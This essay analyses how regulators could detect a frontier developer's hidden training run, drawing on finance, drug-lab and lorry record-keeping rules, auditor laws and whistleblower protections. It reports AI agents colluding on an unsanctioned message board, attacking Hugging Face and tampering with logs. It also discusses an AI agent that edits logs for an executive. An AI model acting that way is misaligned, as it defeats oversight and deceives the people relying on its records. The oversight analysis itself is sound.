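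It is less clear who would provide that protection. The registry is internal, and the security team that reads the alerts ultimately works for the executive. The Code calls for outside security reviews only if the company lacks the expertise to do them itself.

### Messages that banks never archived

Financial regulators have long dealt with records that a company should have made but didn't. Mondaq's *Dance Like No One Is Watching* explains that under SEC Rule 17a-4(b)(4), US brokers must keep the messages they send and receive about their business for at least three years. If a trader discusses a deal on WhatsApp using a personal phone and the message never enters the firm's archive, the firm has broken the rule even though nothing was deleted from the archive.

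In December 2021, JPMorgan agreed to pay $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), for recordkeeping failures. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures and Agrees to Pay $125 Million* (2021), the firm's brokerage arm admitted that from at least January 2018 to November 2020 its employees often discussed business by text, WhatsApp and personal email. The firm kept none of those messages. Managing directors and other senior supervisors, who were responsible for enforcing the firm's ban on such messages, also sent them.

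The case came to light because a third party also had copies of JPMorgan's messages. The CFTC (2021) had subpoenaed the firm for communications about some of its trading, and then received messages from the third party, including some that the firm should have produced. When CFTC staff raised this, the firm told them it knew the practice was widespread and longstanding. The CFTC traced it back to at least July 2015.

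The regulators could prove that thousands of messages were missing. Failing to keep the messages was itself the violation, so the regulators did not have to prove what the messages contained or that anyone had used them to commit fraud. But the firm acknowledged that its failures had delayed the SEC investigators' access to evidence and in some instances ended it permanently.

The SEC then investigated other firms. Finance Magnates reports that 16 of them paid $1.1 billion in 2022 and 11 paid $289 million in 2023. In 2024, one group of 16 firms paid over $81 million and another of 26 paid about $393 million. The CFTC ordered 11 institutions to pay more than $710 million in September 2022 alone. The SEC counted 95 actions over unrecorded messages since fiscal year 2022, totaling $2.3 billion, or about $24 million each on average (reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement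 Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026).

A private legal dispute can also expose a gap in a company's records. Benjamin Edwards, a US brokerage firm, banned its staff from texting about business but had no procedure for checking whether they obeyed. In an arbitration over its recruitment of a rival's staff, it produced only some of the text messages it had to hand over. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, opened an investigation after reviewing the 2022 arbitration award, and the firm paid a $750,000 fine.

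The SEC's current leadership thinks its predecessors brought too many of these cases. It says they identified no direct harm to investors in them, and it has moved resources towards fraud and market manipulation, according to Mondaq's *2026 Mid-Year Update On SEC And CFTC Enforcement* (2026). In the year to September 2026, the SEC (2026) obtained $343 million in civil penalties for all violations, less than a third of what the 16 firms paid over missing messages in 2022.

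The criticism is partly fair, since most of the missing messages were presumably harmless and $24 million is a large fine for failing to archive them. But an investigator looking for harm would want to read those messages, so finding no harm without them is weak evidence that there was none. The SEC also said in 2021 that JPMorgan's record-keeping failures had hindered several of the agency's investigations.

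### Disabled audit trails and lorry tachographs

American drug makers must keep complete data from all the laboratory tests needed to show that a drug meets its specifications, and must document certain steps "at the time of performance". The audit trail on a laboratory computer can show whether someone ran a test, disliked the result and ran it again. In warning letters to drug makers, the FDA has objected to laboratories using instruments with the audit trail turned off. In its 2018 guidance on data integrity, the agency said that inspectors had increasingly found such problems, which had led to warning letters, import bans and court-supervised settlements.

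An inspector can use an instrument's settings, or leftover test files that don't match the official results, to establish that its audit trail was switched off. It may be impossible to reconstruct what the laboratory did while it was off. The FDA doesn't need to, because US law treats a drug as "adulterated" if its maker did not follow good manufacturing practice, even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself.

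An AI law that took this approach would ban a company from selling a model if part of its training had no log. Such a ban would worry most developers far more than a $1 million fine. It would have less effect on the executive's private copy, which nobody intends to sell, unless it also covered the original model.

The system for European lorries is the most complete of the three. Most goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes carry a tachograph, a device that automatically records distance, speed and the driver's hours at the wheel. Regulation 165/2014 forbids drivers and hauliers to falsify, conceal, suppress or destroy its data. The device also records some interruptions, such as a loss of power or a journey without a driver card. If it breaks down, the driver must record the missing information by hand and the haulier must have the device repaired. If the lorry can't return to base within a week,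 the repair must be done during the journey. At a roadside check, the driver must be able to account for that day and the previous 56, including time spent away from the vehicle.

An inspector can often prove that a journey is missing from a lorry's records without knowing who drove or why. If the odometer stood at 80,000 kilometres at the end of one recorded trip and 80,400 at the start of the next, someone drove 400 kilometres without recording them properly. Toll and fuel receipts may then show where the lorry went.

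Member states must check at least 3 percent of the days worked by drivers under these rules, some at the roadside and others at the haulier's premises.

### The cases nobody caught

These examples are all violations that a regulator found, so they can't show how many it missed. The 95 SEC actions might cover nearly every firm with the problem or only a small fraction. The SEC chose where to look and invited firms to report themselves, so the number of cases depended heavily on its effort. When its priorities changed, new cases became less likely, whether or not traders had stopped using WhatsApp.

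Detected cases also tend to be the ones that are easier to detect. JPMorgan admitted that its practices "were not hidden within the firm", and so many employees took part that an outsider was likely to hand over a message eventually. The executive's team has only a few members, all with good reason to keep quiet, and a training run doesn't leave a copy with someone else the way a message does.

Tachograph checks come closest to providing a usable estimate, because they cover 3 percent of all days worked. If inspectors chose days at random and noticed every offence, 30 offences in that sample would suggest about 1,000 in total. But inspectors pay more attention to hauliers with poor records, which makes the estimate too high, and they miss some skilful tampering, which makes it too low. No regulator is known to check AI developers' training logs at random, so nobody can estimate even roughly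 how often developers turn logging off.

### What makes a gap visible

Regulators in these older sectors can find and punish a missing record because the duty to record is continuous, a gap is itself a violation, and someone else often has records they can check against. AI developers' duties mostly lack all three features.

| | Brokers' messages | Drug laboratories | Lorries | Frontier training runs |
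|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of continuous recording | Yes, for every business message | Yes, for all required tests | Yes, for driving and rest | No |
| Gap is a violation in itself | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the driver fills it in after a breakdown | Only if the company's framework promised the log |
| Someone else with a record | The other person in the conversation | Sometimes, such as an outside laboratory | Toll operators and fuel stations | A cloud provider, if the company rents its processors |

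A duty to log continuously makes gaps in a log informative. If engineers log only the jobs they consider important, a day with no entries may just mean that no important jobs ran. But if the scheduler has to write an entry every hour, even when nothing is running, a three-hour gap can't be due to inactivity.

If a gap in the records were itself a violation, the regulator would have to prove only that records are missing, and the company couldn't defend itself by pointing out that nobody knows what happened during the gap. Honest companies would need some protection, because computers sometimes fail. The rules for tachographs, the devices that record truck drivers' hours, offer a sensible model. A company could comply by reporting the outage promptly, explaining it and using a backup until the log was working again.

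Neither of these rules would expose a training run on machines that the company had never connected to the log, because the log would continue without interruption. Exposing such a run takes a second record held by someone else. A cloud provider has to measure how many processors its customers use in order to bill them. Under EU cybersecurity rules adopted in October 2024, cloud and data-centre companies must also keep logs that include, where appropriate, privileged access and the use of system resources. These rules are meant to help the companies detect attacks, and they don't require anyone to compare the logs with a customer's training records.

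A developer that owns its data centres receives no such bill. Its electricity supplier meters the entire site, but a short job would barely change the reading.

### Comparing a bill with a log

Suppose a developer rents 512 processors for 72 hours. The cloud provider bills it for 36,864 processor-hours (512 × 72), but the developer's training log accounts for only 30,000. The other 6,864 processor-hours, 18.6 percent of those billed, are missing from the log.

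That looks suspicious, but the difference could be entirely innocent. A bill usually counts the time for which a customer reserved the processors, while a training log may count only the time for which they were working. Crashes and restarts are also normal in training, as they were for Olmo 3. The company might explain most of the gap like this:

| Explanation | Processor-hours |
|---|---|
| All 512 processors idle for 4 hours while staff set up the job and shut it down | 2,048 |
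| All 512 idle for 6 hours after two crashes | 3,072 |
| 16 faulty processors unused for the other 62 hours | 992 |
| Still unexplained | 752 |
| Total | 6,864 |

The remaining 752 processor-hours are about 2 percent of the bill. The provider may have rounded up the rental period, or its clock and the developer's may have started the day at different times. Another team might have used some of the processors to evaluate a model and recorded this in a different log. The cloud provider's maintenance records may contain evidence of the crashes and the faulty processors. An inspector could ask for that evidence and might reasonably investigate no further.

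Yet the hidden fine-tune would fit easily into those 752 hours. If a modern AI processor manages 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice, a fine-tune of 6 × 10^19 operations, the size used in earlier examples, needs 150,000 processor-seconds, or about 42 processor-hours. All 512 processors together could finish it in about five minutes. Even if the job took ten times as long because of loading the model, saving checkpoints and a few failed attempts, it would use only 420 processor-hours.

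Comparing totals is much better at detecting a large run. At the same speed, the 10^24 operations that the larger Olmo 3 model needed for its initial pre-training would take nearly 700,000 processor-hours. That is about 19 times the total billed, too large a gap for crashes and rounding to plausibly explain.

To find a small run, an inspector would have to compare individual jobs instead of totals, matching each job's start and end times in the provider's records with an entry in the developer's log. This is possible only if the provider records jobs separately. If it just rents out 512 processors for three days, its bill will be the same whether the developer ran one job on them or twenty.

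A mismatch does not by itself violate the AI Act or SB 53. If the European Commission asked about it and the company truthfully replied that it had no log for those hours, not having the log would violate neither law unless the company had promised to keep one.

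## Auditors and whistleblowers as checks on the developer's record

Somebody has to compare a cloud provider's records with a developer's training log to find any contradictions. An auditor could do this as part of a routine check, and an employee who knew about a hidden fine-tune could tell a regulator where to look.

### The Illinois audit

The law firm Akerman points out that California and New York have no clear way yet to verify that a developer follows its own framework. Illinois will use outside auditors under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the law's central section.

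That section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies to follow a framework, bans false statements and requires companies to keep redacted information for five years. The auditor can see the unredacted version of anything the company published under the act. If a company had deleted the unredacted original after two years, as in the earlier example, an auditor who asked for it in the third year would find out.

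The auditor may also see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the act doesn't mention training logs. If the company's framework commits it to logging every access to unreleased weights, the auditor can hardly check this without reading some of the log. If the commitment is vaguer, the company could hand over its written policy and argue that the raw log is unnecessary.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But a developer that dislikes one year's audit can hire a different firm the next year, and the state has no say in the choice.

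The company can also make auditors work on its premises and forbid them to copy or keep anything. This is a sensible precaution against theft, but it leaves auditors with little evidence to support their findings if someone later disputes them. Federal law requires accountants who audit companies with publicly traded securities to keep their working papers, but the act doesn't require this of its auditors.

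The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years, which is longer than any period in SB 53 or the final RAISE Act. It must publish a redacted copy within 30 days and send that copy to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it.

The most useful part of the report may be its "detailed assessment" of the company's internal controls. An auditor who finds no hidden run could still discover that one administrator can switch off the scheduler's log without anyone else's approval. The company might then fix the weakness, or at least have to explain why it hadn't. The act penalises weak controls only if they break a promise in the framework or another of the act's rules.

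If the executive's team had left the fine-tune out of the log, an auditor who read only that log would probably miss it. If the framework promised a complete log and staff knowingly misled the auditor by saying it was complete, the company would breach the ban on false statements, which covers private statements as well as public ones. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Refusing to hand over the log is not on the list of penalised acts, but the Attorney General could argue that an audit without the necessary materials is not the audit the act requires.

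### California's voluntary approach

SB 53 nearly had an audit duty too. A draft from the summer of 2025 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 and keep the auditor's reports. The developer would again have chosen the auditor, and the draft did not specifically mention training logs among the materials the auditor could see. Lawmakers dropped these clauses before passing the bill. The enacted text in AGORA requires a large developer only to describe its approach to using outside assessors and to disclose how much they were involved in assessing each new model. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so.

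California added two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The Office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the scheme as voluntary, and the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) doesn't require any developer to hire one of these organisations. A developer that hires one can pay market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The law gives the organisation no right to see anything, so it can read training logs only if its contract allows it.

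SB 813 gives developers one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. A developer might therefore want an audit to show a court, but would have little reason to give the auditor records that could make the result worse.

AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI developer's controls for compliance with state law to register from 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors can't check their own work or negotiate for a job with a client during an audit. An earlier draft would also have stopped them from working for the client for 12 months afterwards, but the final text lets them apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

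AB 1405 requires an auditor's report to describe any "material gaps" in the evidence or access available, so an auditor who asked for the scheduler's log and didn't get it should report that. The auditor must also keep the report, and the documents needed to support its results, for at least ten years. If those documents included an extract from the log, someone other than the developer would have a copy of that extract. However, AB 1405 gives auditors no power to demand the log, and they deliver their reports to the client, not to the state.

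| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | No |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The client | The developer, if it wants one |
| Who pays? | The developer | Usually the client | Usually the developer |
| What may the auditor see? | Whatever is reasonably necessary | Whatever the client provides | Whatever the contract allows |
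| Are training logs in scope? | Not named, but probably yes if the framework promises them | Not named | Not named |
| What must exist outside the company? | A redacted report | The full report and supporting documents, for ten years | No copy of the developer's records |

AB 1405 could conflict with the Illinois act, because it calls for auditors to keep their evidence, while the Illinois act lets developers stop them from taking any away. AB 1405 probably doesn't apply to an audit that tests compliance only with Illinois law, but an auditing firm that wanted to do one audit for both states would have to negotiate what it could keep.

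### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat faced a similar system. Since 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution have had to hire auditors to measure their emissions in three seasons each year. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test what would happen if the plants no longer chose or paid their auditors.

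The old system had many formal safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. The economists inferred from this that auditors often didn't take all the readings.

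Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants. They randomly put about half of these under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

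Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system cut this to about 6 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The plants also polluted less, and the dirtiest made the biggest reductions.

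The lesson about choosing and paying auditors probably applies to AI too. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, which removes the most direct incentive to please a client. But an auditor in Illinois could still win business by building a reputation for leniency, as auditors in Gujarat could. Limits on conflicts of interest, such as those in AB 1405, resemble the safeguards that existed on paper in Gujarat but failed.

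The study doesn't justify expecting an 80 percent fall in false AI audits, though. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. They also introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements. They thought each part depended on the others. Without repeat measurements, for example, a plant could have bribed its assigned auditor.

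Repeating a measurement is much harder for a training run than for a factory. A second team can take its own reading from a factory's chimney ten days after the auditor's, because the chimney is still smoking. The executive's fine-tune would be over by then, and without an outside record, a second auditor who read the same doctored log would make the same mistake as the first.

Duflo and colleagues mention another way to test an auditor, a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something to see whether the person monitoring reports it. A developer's board could have a trusted engineer run a harmless fine-tune outside the log to see whether the auditor notices. The directors would have to be willing to do this without telling the chief executive.

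Frontier AI also has far fewer companies to audit. In Gujarat, an audit team could take on up to 15 plants a year. If a team faked one reading at each plant, and inspectors had a 20 percent chance of repeating each reading, they had about a 96 percent chance of repeating at least one fake. At the same rate, an AI auditor with a single client would face only a 20 percent chance of a repeat audit. But with so few developers, a state could repeat every audit. The independent experts whom the European Commission can appoint are closer to Gujarat's system because the developer doesn't choose them, although their job is to test AI models.

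### Outsiders in OpenAI's offices

In August 2026, outsiders reconstructed much of the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI's records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

Transcripts of what OpenAI's AI agents wrote and did show that about 1,200 agents shared an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents trying to cheat on their test also tried to tamper with logs. Developers may therefore have to protect their records from their own models as well as from their staff.

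No law required OpenAI to give these investigators access. OpenAI arranged the investigation itself and also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. OpenAI set 7 to 13 July as the main period of the incident, although the published investigation covers dates back to 26 June. When the investigators noted gaps in their data, OpenAI provided a more comprehensive set of transcripts during a further visit on 15 and 16 August. METR (2026) believes this greatly strengthened the report. The investigators also state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they mention.

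OpenAI's cooperation counts in its favour, but a company with more to hide could have withheld the fuller transcripts. Some readers objected that the investigators had no access to the internal research model behind about 95 percent of the activity, and that they had relied on AI models, including one involved in the incident, to analyse the transcripts.

METR wants outsiders to have much more access in future. According to The Decoder, it thinks that to investigate thoroughly, they need to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changed. An Illinois auditor might get some of this access by arguing that it was reasonably necessary, but the act doesn't guarantee any of it.

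The executive's hidden fine-tune would be harder to reconstruct than the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had noticed the attack, so there was an obvious event to investigate. The agents had also written to one another, so a message missing from one transcript might survive in another. The fine-tune would have no outside victim, at least at first, and might leave only a few log entries.

### Evaluators who stay

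An embedded evaluator would work inside a developer for longer than a brief investigation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Neither company appears to have published detailed terms, so it is hard to judge what has come of these pledges.

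An evaluator who can read the scheduler's log at any time could notice an unexplained job while the people who ran it still remembered it, but one who must request each file would have little advantage over a visiting auditor. The strength of this check also depends on whether evaluators can report their findings to a regulator and whether the company can end the arrangement when it dislikes those findings.

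Embedded evaluators could help even without reading every log entry. If the company kept its log in a hash chain, an evaluator could take a copy of the latest hash each evening and keep it outside the company.

For now, the pledge seems to depend mainly on the companies' goodwill, but either company could make it enforceable in California by writing the pledge and what the evaluators may see into its frontier AI framework.

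### Which employees the law protects

SB 53's whistleblower chapter mainly protects a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish such an employee for giving information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53's rules for developers or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

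If one of these employees shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can order temporary protection while the case continues, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees.

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give the reporting employee monthly updates and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter. It need not share a report with an officer or director whom the employee has accused, so the executive need not receive a report about the fine-tune, but SB 53 does not prohibit a colleague from mentioning it to the executive.

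The engineer who ran the fine-tune might not be a covered employee, because training models is not the same job as managing their risks. California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, also protects other employees who tell a government agency or a manager about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. The engineer would still need a violation to report, and the hidden fine-tune might not be one if the framework is vaguely worded.

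If the law required developers to log training runs, switching the log off would itself be a violation. An engineer could then report it with legal protection, without having to work out what an executive planned to do with the model. This would be a substantial benefit even if regulators didn't routinely read the log.

Illinois protects almost the same group of employees and adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of those they can report to. The list doesn't include the outside auditor, even though the same act creates the audit. A safety researcher who told the auditor about a missing log entry would have to rely on some other law for protection.

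European law protects more people. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders as well as employees. They can report reasonable suspicions, attempts to conceal a breach, and conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without strictly breaking them. This last category might cover a developer that used the research exclusion to hide a model it was using for something else.

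A whistleblower in the EU can go straight to the authorities, and the AI Office has an online tool for anonymous reports. The Whistleblower Directive protects whistleblowers who go to the press mainly when the authorities have failed to act in time, when there is an imminent danger to the public, or when reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve little. If an employer punishes someone after a protected report, the employer must prove that the report was not the reason.

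The directive works through the national laws of EU member states, so it would help an engineer in Dublin more than one in San Francisco. If the engineer in San Francisco told the AI Office about the fine-tune, SB 53 would not expressly protect that disclosure, because its list of recipients does not include foreign regulators. Telling California's Attorney General would be safer. SB 53 expressly lets the Attorney General pass covered employees' reports to the federal government and state bodies, but it does not mention regulators abroad.

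### Whether anyone would speak up

A required record would give a witness specific evidence to cite. Without one, a former engineer might say that the team made a private copy of the model's weights in March, and the company might say that the engineer was mistaken or bitter about leaving. If the law required a log of every access to the weights, the engineer could name the date and the account, and the company would have to produce the entry or explain why it had none.

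The engineer could also bring evidence. A 2016 federal law protects a person from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. That would cover handing over an extract from a training log. If the company used a hash chain, the engineer might need only the final fingerprint, a string short enough to copy onto paper. Giving it to a lawyer that day would establish when the engineer had it.

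Keeping records for years would help witnesses who speak up late. An engineer might run a job that an executive described as safety testing, then learn six months later that the executive had been using the model for something else. If the job scheduler deleted its entries after 90 days, the engineer's only evidence would be their memory of a job that had looked ordinary.

The obvious objection is that the executive would choose people who wouldn't report the run. If a team has four members, each with an independent 0.5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 2 percent. Doubling the team with equally loyal members would raise that chance only to about 4 percent.

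A record-keeping duty could make hiding a training run depend on people the executive didn't choose. Suppose hiding the run also required the help of an administrator who maintains the log and a security analyst who reads the alerts, each with a 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that someone would speak up would rise from 2 percent to almost 12 percent. These figures are invented, and real colleagues influence one another, but two ordinary employees could easily raise the chance of exposure more than several extra loyalists would.

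This works only if the executive needs those two people. A chief executive who can give the loyal team administrator rights could bypass both. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* also raises the concern that advanced AI could replace the staff whose cooperation a leader would otherwise need. If an AI agent could prepare the data, start the job and edit the log, the executive might be the only human witness.

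A law that only required a log would not solve this problem. Requiring a second person to approve any change to the logging would help more, as long as the executive couldn't choose or dismiss that person and the system enforced the rule. The loyal team would then have to persuade an outsider to help or find a way around the control.
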